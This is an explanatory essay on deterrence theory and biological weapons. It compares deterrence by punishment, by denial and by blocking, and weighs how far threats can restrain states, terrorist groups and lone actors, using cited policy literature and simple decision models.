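# Deterrence, Non-State Actors and Biological Threat Assessment

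## Deterrence, escalation ladders and the claim about non-state actors

A biological weapon uses a disease-causing organism, or a poison that an organism produces, to harm people, animals or crops. People who plan defences against such weapons often argue that the right defence depends on the attacker. If a state attacks, they reason, the victim can trace the attack and retaliate, and a government that knows this will hesitate. A small group may leave no trail and own nothing worth striking. On this view, threats can restrain governments, but defenders have to stop groups and individuals by other means, chiefly by keeping them from gaining the ability to make weapons.

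The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, also expects controls on materials or knowledge to work poorly against states, as it explains in its introduction to a set of essays on bioweapons policy (NTI, 2024). Many states have plenty of money, and ordinary bioscience uses much of the same knowledge and equipment as weapons work. NTI therefore focuses on states' incentives instead.

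In *Deterring Terrorism* (winter 2005–06), the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva dispute the view that threats cannot work on terrorists. They list the usual reasons for that view, which are that terrorists are so motivated that they are willing to die, and that even those who do fear punishment "lack a return address" for anyone to strike. The same reasoning extends to non-state actors generally, meaning groups or individuals not acting for a government. It fits less well where a group has a state sponsor, a government that knowingly gives it weapons, money or shelter.

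The basic terms of deterrence theory come from people thinking about two nuclear superpowers, so applying them to a handful of people in a rented building takes some care. Osinga and Sweijs (2021), in *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, follow the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf in dividing the research into four waves. The atomic bomb prompted the first, after the Second World War. Formal models and game theory dominated the second, in the late 1950s and 1960s, when Glenn Snyder, Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn published the work that still supplies most of the vocabulary. In the third, from the 1970s, researchers tested the theory against cases and statistics. Only the fourth, after the Cold War, took up "rogue" states and, after September 2001, terrorist groups.

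### Punishment, denial and blocking

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by changing what it expects to gain or lose. For example, chaining up a bicycle outside a railway station may deter a man who would like to steal it.

Deterrence by punishment, which US military documents call cost imposition, threatens a penalty after the act. A man who wants to steal a bicycle might leave it because a camera covers the rack and he expects a fine. Deterrence by denial convinces the actor that the act will fail or achieve little. If there is no camera but the lock is very thick, the man might walk on because he expects to saw at it for half an hour and get nowhere. Blocking takes away the ability to act, whatever the actor has decided. If the police have confiscated the man's bolt cutters and no shop will sell him another pair, he may want the bicycle as much as ever but be unable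 to take it.

Denial and blocking are easy to confuse because a lock can do both. Denial changes a thief's choice, so he has to see the lock and believe it will hold. A flimsy lock will deter him if it looks strong. A strong lock hidden under a cover will not deter him, because he does not know it is there, but it will still stop him. Blocking does not depend on what he believes, so it works just as well on a thief who is drunk, reckless or indifferent to prison.

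Snyder drew much the same line between deterrence, which works on the enemy's "intentions", and what he called defence, which reduces the enemy's "capability" (quoted in Aihito Yamashita, *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*). Thomas Schelling contrasted coercion with brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion needs a victim who can suffer or has something to lose, and who can avoid the suffering or loss by complying. Schelling's everyday example was jail, where success means many thieves behind bars if the purpose is to keep thieves off the street, but very few if the purpose is to frighten people out of stealing.

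Writers on terrorism do not always distinguish deterrence from blocking. In *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19* (2021), Al Mauroni, then director of the US Air Force's centre for deterrence studies, reports that some academics think "deterrence by denial" may work against terrorists if it denies them weapons material, money and state support. Much of this is blocking. The label matters because people who agree about locking up materials can still disagree, only in words, about whether terrorists "can be deterred".

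Snyder's distinction between punishment and denial, set out in a 1959 monograph, concerned the defence of Western Europe. Denial meant being able to stop an enemy from taking territory. Punishment meant threatening nuclear retaliation if it tried. He conceded that nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between the two, but they have different strengths, and a formula that Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George helps to show them. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

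p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the cost to the attacker, R is the damage the attacker expects to suffer, and B is the benefit of the attack. Rearranged, the condition says that p must be greater than B / (B + C + R).

Suppose the bicycle is worth 200 to the thief. If the police catch him, he loses it along with tools worth 50, and pays a fine (R) of 250. He will hold back if he thinks the chance of getting caught (p) is above 200 / 500, or 40 per cent. With a fine of 1,750, a 10 per cent chance is enough. Nuclear threats are attractive for the same reason, because the damage is so large that even a modest probability of it should give an attacker pause. If the thief does not care about fines at all, R falls to zero and the chance has to exceed 80 per cent. If nobody can identify him, p is close to zero and no realistic fine will deter him.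 The claim about non-state actors is that p is lower because they are hard to trace, and R is lower because they are ready to die.

Yamashita uses the same terms to compare the two forms of deterrence. Under punishment, R is high but p is generally low, because a defender may be unwilling to carry out a hugely destructive threat, especially against an enemy able to reply in kind. Under denial, p is high because the defences are already in place, while R is low and fairly easy to estimate. The thick lock is certain to delay the thief by half an hour, whereas prison would be far worse for him but may never happen.

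### Kahn's ladder and a ladder for biological attack

There are many possible responses between doing nothing and nuclear war, and the best-known description of them is Herman Kahn's. Kahn was a physicist who became a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force. His 1965 book *On Escalation* described a conflict as a ladder on which each step brings the opponents closer to all-out war, and on which they have to make decisions before climbing further. A review in The Harvard Crimson (1965) counted 44 rungs, divided into seven groups by six thresholds. The rungs run from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. According to Prospect magazine, "Confrontation of Wills" is rung four, "Large Conventional War" rung twelve and "Barely Nuclear War" rung fifteen,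 so more than half of the ladder is above the first use of a nuclear weapon.

Kahn chose a ladder because people can climb down one as well as up, and he wanted to show that nuclear war need not be a single uncontrollable rush. He also called the ladder a metaphor and a "scenario generator", and Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes his warning against treating it as a rigid template for every crisis. The historian Lawrence Freedman told Prospect that it is "too neat", and dangerously misleading without Kahn's explanations. Kahn drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that looked quite different from the American one, so he knew that two sides may not see the same rungs. Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's defence ministry, pointed out that Britain and France never had the forces to go through Kahn's phases.

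The phrase "deterrence ladder" has no settled meaning. *Adding Rungs to the (De)Escalation Ladder*, in the British magazine Progress, uses a similar image to describe how cuts after the Cold War "remove rungs" from Britain's defences and leave nothing between limited conventional war and Trident, the country's submarine-launched nuclear missile. The phrase is best taken as a description of the graded responses that a defender leads a would-be attacker to expect. Unlike Kahn's ladder, which records both sides' moves as a conflict grows, a deterrence ladder lists one side's possible responses to a single act, and the defender may go straight to any of them.

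The escalation ladder for a biological attack has four rungs, the lowest of which is exposure and diplomatic isolation. This rung has force because two treaties have made biological weapons illegitimate. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, also prohibited states from developing or possessing biological weapons. The convention has no inspection system, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001. Still, if a government is caught breaking its promise, allies and neutral countries can hold that against it.

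The next rung is sanctions, in which other governments cut off trade, finance or technology. Conventional strikes come next, for example on the laboratories or military units responsible. The top rung is nuclear retaliation. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia all reserve the right to use nuclear weapons to deter non-nuclear strategic attacks, according to the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* (2024). Mauroni traces the American version to the policy of answering in kind, which every president kept up to Nixon. The threat of a nuclear response replaced that policy when Nixon ended the US offensive biological programme.

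Each rung depends on the attacker having something to lose at that level, such as embassies, export earnings, air bases or cities. Five people with a laboratory have none of these. Each rung also depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out or supported an attack with enough confidence to act on it. Higher rungs presumably require stronger evidence, since a government can expel diplomats on evidence that would never justify a missile strike. Attribution is hard for biological attacks, though how hard is a question for forensic science.

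### Four requirements, and why biological weapons strain them

US defence doctrine gives four requirements for deterrence. The first is capability, meaning that the defender can do what it threatens. The second is communication, meaning that the threat reaches the right people. The third is comprehension, meaning that those people understand what will trigger the response and what will follow. The fourth is credibility, meaning that they believe the defender would carry out the threat. The last three depend at least partly on what the attacker thinks. Mauroni says that the adversary decides whether deterrence has succeeded.

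Several features of biological weapons strain all four. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) mentions three: a state can conceal development inside legitimate science, the effects may be delayed or ambiguous, and attribution is often difficult. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) adds the risk that an attacker infects its own forces, and argues that the secrecy around biological weapons programmes undermines deterrence.

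Capability is a problem mostly for denial. A defender would have to persuade attackers that vaccines, treatments and early warning would make any attack fail. Mauroni thinks the United States cannot do this, given the number of possible agents, the hundreds of unprotected cities and the limited countermeasures, and concludes that it must keep relying on punishment. Two weeks before his article appeared, Parthemore and Weber (2021) had argued for denial on the same website, in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*. DiEuliis and Giordano consider denial a staple of defence but insufficient by itself. These arguments leave open whether partial defences could deter a weaker attacker with only one agent and one chance to use it.

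Communication of deterrent threats has suffered from neglect as much as from the difficulties of biology. National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026), a study for the US Defense Department, finds that the United States has no holistic strategy for deterring biological weapons and has not fully communicated one. Schelling pointed out that a threat must come with an assurance, because the other side needs to know which behaviour will spare it. The forbidden act is obvious for a tank division, but it is much harder to say exactly what would bring a response when a laboratory could be making vaccines. Defensive research programmes also have legitimate secrets.

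Comprehension suffers because a deliberate outbreak can look natural. Early cases may resemble ordinary illness, and days or weeks can pass before anybody suspects an attack. A planner who expects the victim to blame nature may understand the threatened punishment but think it does not apply to him. In George's formula, he has set p near zero, and he may do so even if investigators would have identified him.

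The same doubt weakens credibility, most of all on the top rung. Kahn, in remarks collected by the Hudson Institute, said that deterrence depends a great deal on the other side's estimate of one's determination. He thought that in the early nuclear years Britain could probably have done more damage to the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union could have done to the United States, yet Moscow was not much worried about Britain, while Washington worried a great deal about Moscow. A leader considering nuclear retaliation for an epidemic would have to act weeks after the event, on laboratory evidence that other governments might dispute, and an attacker can foresee that the leader would hesitate. Threats of conventional strikes are more credible. When Prospect asked James Stavridis, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe, how the alliance would respond if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine,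 he suggested conventional strikes.

By contrast, the risk of infecting its own soldiers and citizens can discourage a government from releasing an agent that passes from person to person. This risk exists whether or not anyone traces the attack or is willing to retaliate, so it restrains states even where the four requirements are not met. It does much less to restrain people who have no population to protect and do not expect to survive.

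## In theory: when a threat can stop a state and when it can stop a group

George's formula uses a single probability for retaliation and assumes that an attacker who suffers retaliation also loses the benefit of the attack. This is true of the bicycle thief, because the police make him return the bicycle, but a biological attacker who wanted deaths, panic or revenge has still achieved them after he is punished. A rule for biological attack should therefore count the gain separately from the punishment. It should also give separate probabilities for tracing the attack and for responding to it, since a government has to trace an attack before it can respond, and may then do nothing.

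### The decision rule

With those two changes, the rule is:

payoff of attacking = (s × G) − (t × r × L)

The attacker estimates five quantities: the chance s that the attack succeeds, the value G of success, the chance t that the victim traces the attack, the chance r that the victim then responds, and the loss L that the response would inflict. The attacker holds back if the payoff of attacking is lower than the payoff of restraint, which is assumed to be zero for now.

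The numbers in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In every row the gain from success is 10, the chance of tracing is 0.6 and the chance of a response is 0.8.

| Attacker | Chance of success | Loss from the response | Payoff of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.5 | 50 | 5 − 24 = −19 |
| Group | 0.5 | 2 | 5 − 0.96 = about +4 |
| Group facing strong defences | 0.05 | 2 | 0.5 − 0.96 = about −0.5 |
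| Attacker indifferent to retaliation, facing strong defences | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 |

The state holds back, and would do so even if it thought the victim had only a 13 per cent chance of tracing the attack. Attribution therefore does not have to be very reliable to restrain an attacker with that much at stake.

The group attacks. Even if it were certain that the victim would trace the attack and respond, it would lose 2 and expect to gain 5, so better forensic science alone cannot change its decision. Denial can change it if there is also some punishment. If vaccines and early warning persuade the group that its chance of success is 5 per cent, its expected gain falls to 0.5, and the small punishment it faces is enough to deter it. The turning point is a chance of success a little under 10 per cent.

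The attacker in the last row does not care about retaliation. Stronger defences shrink the payoff but never take it below zero, so any defence short of a perfect one can stop this attacker only by blocking the attack, not by deterring it.

That result assumes the attacker loses nothing by trying. Suppose the years of work, the money spent and the risk of arrest along the way together count as a loss of 1 for the indifferent attacker. His payoff falls to −0.5 and he gives up. Trager and Zagorcheva make a similar point about timing, treating an attack as a long process. They note that Mohammed Atta began planning and recruiting for the September 2001 attacks in Hamburg in 1996. Success is very uncertain at the start, so a milder punishment or a lower chance of detection deters as much then as harsher punishment or likelier detection would later. Even someone willing to die in an attack that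 was certain to succeed may not want to spend five years on one that will probably fail.

A group can also benefit from a failed attack, which weakens deterrence by denial. In *Deterring the Undeterrable*, Wilner (2011) describes al-Qaeda's plots against aircraft in 2006, 2009 and 2010. Aircraft are among the best-defended civilian targets, and he thinks the group kept trying because the plots drew attention whether or not they worked. If failure is worth 1 to the group in the third row, its payoff rises from about −0.5 to about +0.5, and denial no longer deters it. This is a problem for biodefence because a release that made nobody ill could still frighten a city.

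Restraint may also be worth more or less than zero to a group. Trager and Zagorcheva stress that deterrence involves offers as well as threats. A group that expects +4 from attacking will hold back if restraint is worth +5, perhaps because a foreign power has promised to stay out of a local conflict that the group cares about more. The group has to believe the promise. Wilner points out that the United States has vowed to crush al-Qaeda, so the group's members could hardly expect the Americans to stop hunting them if they behaved better. When a group expects the same loss whether it attacks or holds back, that loss doesn't affect its choice. The same is true of a government that expects a foreign army to overthrow it whatever it does, so deterrence can fail against states too.

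### What each rung can take away

The size of L differs between the four rungs of the ladder: exposure, sanctions, conventional strikes and nuclear retaliation.

Exposure and isolation hurt a government that needs other governments' goodwill, though perhaps not very much. The strategist Fred Iklé thought in 1961 that world opinion did little to punish countries that broke arms-control agreements because "its memory is so short". Amanda Moodie Muldowney, who revisits his article in the essays NTI published, reports his view that criticism matters only if it quickly leads to political or military change that damages the violator. A terrorist group may even welcome exposure. Wilner lists publicity and prestige among the things terrorists value, along with popular sympathy, religious legitimacy, safe havens and trust between comrades. Exposure brings publicity but may reduce sympathy, so its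 effect depends on what the group's supporters think of killing people with disease. For a scientist working alone who hopes to stay anonymous, exposure mainly leads to a police investigation.

The ladder has no separate rung for prosecution, although people without a state have more reason to expect a trial than an air strike. Moodie Muldowney describes how Germany, France and Sweden have brought cases over chemical attacks in Syria under universal jurisdiction, which lets a country try crimes that foreigners committed abroad. She suggests that the prospect of a trial might deter some people who would otherwise help with a biological weapon. Everyone has liberty to lose, but whether the threat of prison deters a person depends on how much they value that liberty compared with the aim of the attack.

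Sanctions only work against a target that has trade, bank accounts or a need to travel. They have a mixed record against states. According to the research that Moodie Muldowney cites, they work better when the target knows exactly what it must do to end them and when many countries take part. Governments can also freeze the money of a group or its leaders, as Saudi Arabia did with Osama bin Laden in 1994, but this has little effect on a plot that needs little money. President George W. Bush told cadets at the West Point military academy in June 2002 that the September 11 attacks cost a few hundred thousand dollars, less than the price of a tank.

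Conventional strikes need a target with a known location, so Wilner thinks a group becomes easier to threaten as it comes to resemble a state, with a central leadership, territory and schools or clinics to run. His example is Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement whose Beirut stronghold Israel flattened in 2006. Before Israel's next war, in Gaza in 2008–09, an Israeli general warned that every village that fired on Israel would be hit the same way. During that war, only about half a dozen rockets came from Lebanon. This is consistent with deterrence, but Hezbollah may have had other reasons to stay out. Against groups without territory, states have turned to killing individual leaders. Wilner thinks this deters as well as disrupts, since leaders who send others to die often want to live.

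The threat of nuclear retaliation can deter only an opponent with cities, an army or a regime to preserve. A group hiding in a city has none of these, and a nuclear strike on the city would kill people who had no part in the attack and may have hated the group. No government could make that threat believable. Parthemore and Weber think that nuclear deterrence is risky even against states and less effective than deterrence by denial, and they want the United States to stop using nuclear weapons to deter biological attack.

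A terrorist movement that governs a province could therefore suffer on the first three rungs, so the ladder does not exactly separate states from non-state actors.

### The case that terrorists are beyond deterrence

The Bush administration held that threats could deter states but not stateless terrorist groups. In a June 2002 speech, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents as *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point* (2002), the president told the cadets that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend". The national security strategy of September 2002 gave two reasons. Its fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, argued that traditional deterrence "will not work" on an enemy whose soldiers seek martyrdom and whose "most potent protection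 is statelessness". The administration reasoned that because threats could not restrain such people, the United States had to act first, and the chapter ends with the case for pre-emptive attack.

Bush was blunter when he returned to West Point in May 2006. He contrasted terrorists with the Soviet Union, which had borders to protect and a capital to defend, and concluded that terrorists "cannot be deterred" (*President Delivers Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy*, 2006).

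The administration's own documents do not quite support this. The 2002 chapter also contains an argument for deterrence by denial: limiting the effects of an attack will help to deter enemies by persuading them that they cannot get what they want. It includes doubts about whether retaliation would restrain the leaders of "rogue states", who in the administration's view gambled with their people's lives. In September 2006, three months after the second speech, the White House published its *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism*, which described a "new deterrence calculus" for weapons of mass destruction. The administration promised an overwhelming response against terrorists who used such weapons and anyone who aided or sponsored them, along with better defences and a well-known ability to find the source of an attack. By then the official position was that retaliation alone might not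 work on people who disregard their own lives, which is a much narrower claim than the one in the speech.

### Three premises and the replies to them

Trager and Zagorcheva wrote between the two speeches. They reply to the two premises already mentioned, that terrorists will die for their ends and have no return address, and to a third, that terrorists are irrational.

Trager and Zagorcheva answer the objection about irrationality by arguing that terrorist groups usually have a ranked set of goals and choose methods that serve them. Weak groups turn to terror because they have no better means. Some have put interest ahead of belief, as al-Qaida did when it decided before the 2003 war to work with Iraq's secular Baathists against the United States. Deterrence can work on actors who calculate imperfectly, as long as costs and benefits influence them enough. Trager and Zagorcheva make this claim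 about groups and allow that it may not be true of every individual who takes part. A group's leaders argue, compare options and have to justify themselves to members, while a person who works alone may have nobody to argue with. The reply is therefore strong for an organisation such as al-Qaida and considerably weaker for a solitary scientist, who is one of the people biosecurity planners worry about most.

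They consider motivation the most serious difficulty, so they sort groups by how far each values its political goals above life, liberty and property, and by whether the deterring state could accommodate any of those goals. Ordinary punishment can deter less motivated groups. A highly motivated group may not fear prison or death, but it does fear for its cause, so a state that can help or harm that cause has something to threaten. In the decision rule, L is large after all, because it includes the group's political goals.

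Most terrorist groups care chiefly about a local conflict, which gives a distant power such as the United States room to bargain. Trager and Zagorcheva's main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist movement in the southern Philippines. The US and Philippine governments accommodated some of its aims and made clear that they could withdraw the concessions if the group worked with al-Qaida. In another case, Hezbollah promised in 1996 to stop attacking targets inside Israel, while Israel and its Lebanese allies promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah went on fighting Israeli forces in southern Lebanon, so the deal limited the violence without ending it. The restraint lasted about ten years, until the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, which began months after the article appeared.

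Trager and Zagorcheva concede that threats cannot deter groups that are both highly motivated and opposed to the deterring state on everything. They think that, from the American point of view, only parts of the al-Qaida network belong in this class. They also warn that such a group may go quiet while it prepares something bigger, making deterrence seem to work when it does not. A long silence from a group that wants a biological weapon would therefore be hard to interpret.

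They accept that terrorists are hard to find but deny that this rules out punishment. States do find members of terrorist groups when they commit the resources, and many groups have operated from known bases. A state can also set back a group's cause without finding anyone, for example by aiding the government the group is fighting or by restricting the group's fundraising. If nobody can find the terrorists, military force will fail as well, so the difficulty of finding them is not a reason to choose force over deterrence.

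These replies work better against some biological attackers than others. A group that wants to force a government to change its policy has to claim its attack, which gives the government a target. A group that only wants to kill people can stay silent. The state then has to identify the attacker from forensic evidence before it can set back the group's cause or put pressure on its supporters.

Trager and Zagorcheva also describe how a state with limited resources can threaten many groups. If it cannot pursue them all, it can announce that it will concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous. Each group then wants to look slightly less dangerous than the others, and since none of them can trust the rest, all of them moderate their behavior. Although the strategy was not designed for biological weapons, it seems well suited to them, because a group that used one would immediately become the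 state's top priority. The threat would do little to deter a group that nobody had heard of before the attack.

### Leaders, financiers and helpers

A large attack usually needs many people, and they do not all want the same things. Davis and Jenkins (2002) build their approach on this in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency. They call deterrence "too limiting and too naive" a concept for the war on terrorism, but much of their advice is about deterring people. They divide al-Qaeda into leaders, lieutenants, financiers, organisers of supplies, foot soldiers, recruiters, sympathetic communities and religious figures. Threats may not deter a particular leader, but they may deter a wealthy man who lives comfortably and sends money in secret. According to Davis and Jenkins, even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk, and martyrdom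 in a failed mission appeals to them less than martyrdom in a successful one.

Their study also has a ladder, which runs from co-opting people and offering inducements, through persuasion, threats and denial, to crushing one enemy to deter the next. Unlike the four rungs for a biological attack, most of its lower steps come before anybody has attacked. A Davis (2012) chapter, *Toward an Analytic Basis for Influence Strategy in Counterterrorism*, develops the approach by modeling why groups choose terrorism and why individuals join, to find where influence is most likely to work.

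Davis and Jenkins make one suggestion, which they call controversial, specifically about biological weapons. They want people in the Middle East to understand that an infectious disease released in the United States would spread through international travel and kill huge numbers of people in their own region. This message to terrorists and their supporters relies on the same risk of self-infection that can restrain governments. It could deter even attackers who are certain that nobody will find them, as long as they care about some of the people the disease would reach. A religious movement that claims to defend a population therefore has a strong reason to heed it, but somebody who wants everyone to die does not.

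Wilner moves further from threats with deterrence by delegitimisation, which means attacking the beliefs that justify an attack, so that would-be attackers and their supporters come to see it as shameful or forbidden. In the decision rule this lowers G, or adds a cost that the attacker imposes on himself. The proposal builds on the restraint that many groups already show. A Hamas official, Abu Shannab, described the use of poison as contrary to Islamic teachings. Al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, rebuked the group's commander in Iraq for brutality that was alienating Muslims. When Sayyid Imam Sharif, a former ally of the movement, renounced its violence in print in 2007, Zawahiri replied with a treatise. Wilner reports that by 2008 al-Qaeda was spending half its airtime defending its legitimacy.

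These episodes show that al-Qaeda's leaders worried about their reputation, but not that anyone abandoned a plot because of an argument about religious law. Wilner acknowledges that successful deterrence leaves few traces to study, and that delegitimisation is far from what most people mean by deterrence. It is most likely to work when an attacker belongs to a community whose approval he wants and the arguments come from members of that community. A foreign government that tried to rule on Islamic law would probably persuade nobody.

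All these approaches are harder to apply to biological weapons because a plot may need few people. A larger plot offers more chances to frighten off a financier, shame a recruit or persuade somebody to go to the police. If one person with the right training can do most of the work, the only people left to influence are that person and perhaps an unwitting supplier.

### Threatening sponsors, suppliers and hosts

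Indirect deterrence means threatening a group's sponsors, suppliers or helpers instead of the group itself. It is attractive because a sponsor state can be located and punished. With the invented numbers from the table, a state that attacks directly expects to lose 24 and gain 5. If giving the weapon to a group instead cuts the chance of tracing from 0.6 to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 8. That is still more than 5, so the state should not hand over the weapon. Trager and Zagorcheva add that a victim will probably respond in proportion to the scale of the attack, so a government may get away with sponsoring small attacks but has much more to fear from a catastrophic one.

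Wilner thinks the threat will work if the group depends heavily on the state and the state does not care very much about the group. Without that dependence, pressure on the state achieves little. In the 1990s Syria sheltered the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which was fighting Turkey, though Syria and the party had little in common. Turkey massed troops on the border and threatened to invade, and Syria expelled the party's leader. The approach breaks down where the group has captured its host. Afghanistan under the Taliban took many of its policy cues from al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, and the historian Lawrence Freedman called it a "terrorist-sponsored state".

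Some supporters of indirect deterrence would extend threats well beyond sponsors. Davis and Jenkins recommend announcing that any state or organisation that even tolerates terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction will face "the full wrath of the United States". They also recommend making clear that Washington will accept weaker evidence of guilt than usual. In February 2008 Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, announced a policy of holding to account any state, group or individual that enabled terrorists to obtain or use such weapons. An essay published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, welcomes Hadley's policy and proposes a broader one, "expanded deterrence", which would cover anyone whose material support, complicity or gross negligence made a catastrophic attack possible.

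The essayist defends including negligence with examples from ordinary law. People who use explosives or keep dangerous animals usually have to pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. American courts can hold a host liable when a drunken guest causes an accident on the way home. Medieval English law made a whole community answer for robberies on its land because it had kept poor watch. In each case the law puts the burden on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. The punishment could be nonviolent, such as confiscation, detention or political pressure.

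The difficulty is credibility, since potential helpers may doubt that the United States would punish people who had not planned an attack and perhaps did not know about it. The essay gives several reasons to think it would. A country that has just lost thousands of citizens is likely to hit back hard, and others know it. Pakistan's government believed the American threat to bomb it after September 2001 and cut its ties with the Taliban. The policy would permit severe retaliation without requiring it, so a helper would only have to fear that the response might be extreme. Investigators would also have a clear question and plenty of time after an attack, which intelligence officers trying to prevent one rarely have.

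Those reasons are convincing for weak states and accomplices, but Wilner explains why they fail for some of the states that matter most. If a group got a weapon because of poor security in Russia or Pakistan, he argues, a threat to retaliate against either country would not be credible, because both could strike back. The threat would also damage the cooperation that helps keep dangerous stockpiles safe. Some intermediaries are easier to threaten. Smugglers and dealers work for money, and Wilner suspects they are more sensitive to punishment than anyone else involved.

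Threatening to punish governments for negligence raises a further problem when the weapon is biological. Universities, hospitals and companies in most countries work with dangerous microbes for good reasons, and the organism used in an attack could come from a laboratory in the victim's own country or an ally's. A government that discovers a theft would normally do best to warn everyone at once, but it has a reason to keep quiet if it expects punishment for letting the theft happen. Promising lighter treatment to governments that report losses promptly would remove some of that incentive, but the promise would have to be made in advance. Indirect deterrence also does not work against an attacker who has no sponsor and makes everything himself.

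### Denial when defences are weak

When punishment cannot reach a group, denial is the natural alternative, and the decision rule shows why it is attractive. Trager and Zagorcheva think denial can work on every kind of terrorist group, including those that no threat would deter. But in the NTI collection, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it could make the problem of biological weapons worse.

A government that relies on denial has to advertise its defences. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, a country would need to detect and identify an agent quickly, keep its health system going through a long emergency, produce new medicines fast, coordinate every level of government and win the public's cooperation. In her view, COVID-19 showed that the United States could not do these things. She adds that BioWatch, a network of air sensors, still produced false alarms after two decades of development,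 and that during a recent bird flu outbreak officials could offer 125 million doses of vaccine within 130 days. Each person needs two doses, so that is enough for about 62 million people. A missile shield is the work of one government department, but defence against disease needs millions of people to cooperate, and an enemy can exploit their distrust.

From this she concludes that claiming to be ready while defences are weak can invite states and terrorist groups to develop biological weapons. Other governments may also mistake a large military biodefence programme for an offensive one. This second danger applies to states, because a terrorist group has no reason to arm itself in response to American vaccine research.

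Parthemore and Weber draw the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. They point out that one vaccine candidate was ready for clinical trials in just over a month, and that discovery, testing and approval then took about 11 months instead of the usual ten years or more. South Korea developed a diagnostic test in two weeks. They blame the poor American response largely on politics, and accept that denial will be credible only when Americans and their leaders are united against biological threats. Both sides think the science went well and the politics badly, but they disagree about whether a government can promise an enemy that the politics will go better next time.

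The decision rule helps show when the empty boast that Ouagrham-Gormley warns about does harm. An attacker who believes the boast holds back. But if he has watched the last epidemic and sees through it, he learns both that the defender fears this weapon and that it cannot cope with it. In the example, defences deter the group only if they bring its estimate of success below about 10 per cent. Defences that lower that estimate from 50 per cent to 30 may save many lives, but they will not change the group's decision. That is a reason to build them for public health, as Ouagrham-Gormley recommends, and to be modest about what they deter.

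She prefers what she calls dissuasion, which means convincing people that a working biological weapon is too hard to make to be worth trying. She argues that the main obstacle is skill that takes years of practice to acquire, and that governments should reinforce this barrier and publicise it. In the decision rule, dissuasion lowers the chance of success earlier than vaccines do, and it draws attention to how much an attempt demands. It could therefore put off even an attacker who does not care about retaliation, as long as he would rather not waste his life on a failure. It works only while the difficulty is real, and a government that exaggerated it would run the same risk as one that exaggerated its vaccines.

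### The people whom no threat can reach

Trager and Zagorcheva take comfort from how few groups are beyond deterrence, but the number of individuals beyond it is less reassuring. Yassif, Korol and Kane, also in the NTI collection, note that non-state actors may hold an apocalyptic vision, and conclude that the best way to stop them is to constrain what they are able to do. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. He argues that human motives vary so widely that a large enough population will contain some of these actors.

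If a share q of people belong to the residual, and N people have the ability to carry out a catastrophic attack, the chance that at least one of the N belongs to it is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose q is one in a million, another invented number. The chance is then about 0.1 per cent with a thousand capable people, 10 per cent with 100,000, 63 per cent with a million and 95 per cent with three million.

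The formula treats capable people as a random sample, but they are not. Years of scientific training may filter out some of the people who want to do harm, while a few may seek the training because they want to do harm. Nobody knows the value of q, and a figure ten times higher or lower would be just as easy to defend. People in the residual may also never attempt an attack, and those who do may fail.

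Whatever the exact value of q, the chance is roughly proportional to q multiplied by N while it is small, so ten times as many capable people means about ten times the risk. If better tools raised the number of capable people from 1,000 to 10,000, the chance would rise from about 0.1 to about 1 per cent. To bring it back down without taking the ability away from anybody, the share of people in the residual would have to fall to one in ten million. Threats cannot achieve that, because the residual consists of the people on whom threats do not work.

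## The record of states with biological weapons programmes

Governments have much more to lose than the people in Bostrom's residual, so their behaviour over the past century is a test of whether threats restrain them. According to NTI, W. Seth Carus reviewed the public evidence for 1915 to 2015 and found 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons. He concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18, about two in five, never had one. Most of the programmes were small, and many were short-lived. The number running at once peaked at perhaps eight in 1990, 15 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

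Governments have used biological weapons much less often than they have built them. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the US National Defense University, lists covert German attacks in the First World War and, in the Second, substantial Japanese attacks on China and some clandestine use against Germany. It describes known use since 1945 as very limited. In some of the later cases, special forces from Rhodesia and South Africa, both diplomatically isolated, used the weapons on a very small scale against insurgents and opponents of the regime, who could not respond in kind.

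Most governments never had a biological weapons programme, and most of those that did never used the weapons in an attack. The threat of escalating responses is mainly a reason not to attack. A government that builds the weapons in secret and stores them risks little unless someone finds out.

### Why the United States gave up its weapons

The United States started its offensive programme during the Second World War. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would give up biological weapons, after what he called the first thorough review of the subject at presidential level. He recalled that people had treated the matter as "taboo" during his eight years on Eisenhower's National Security Council.

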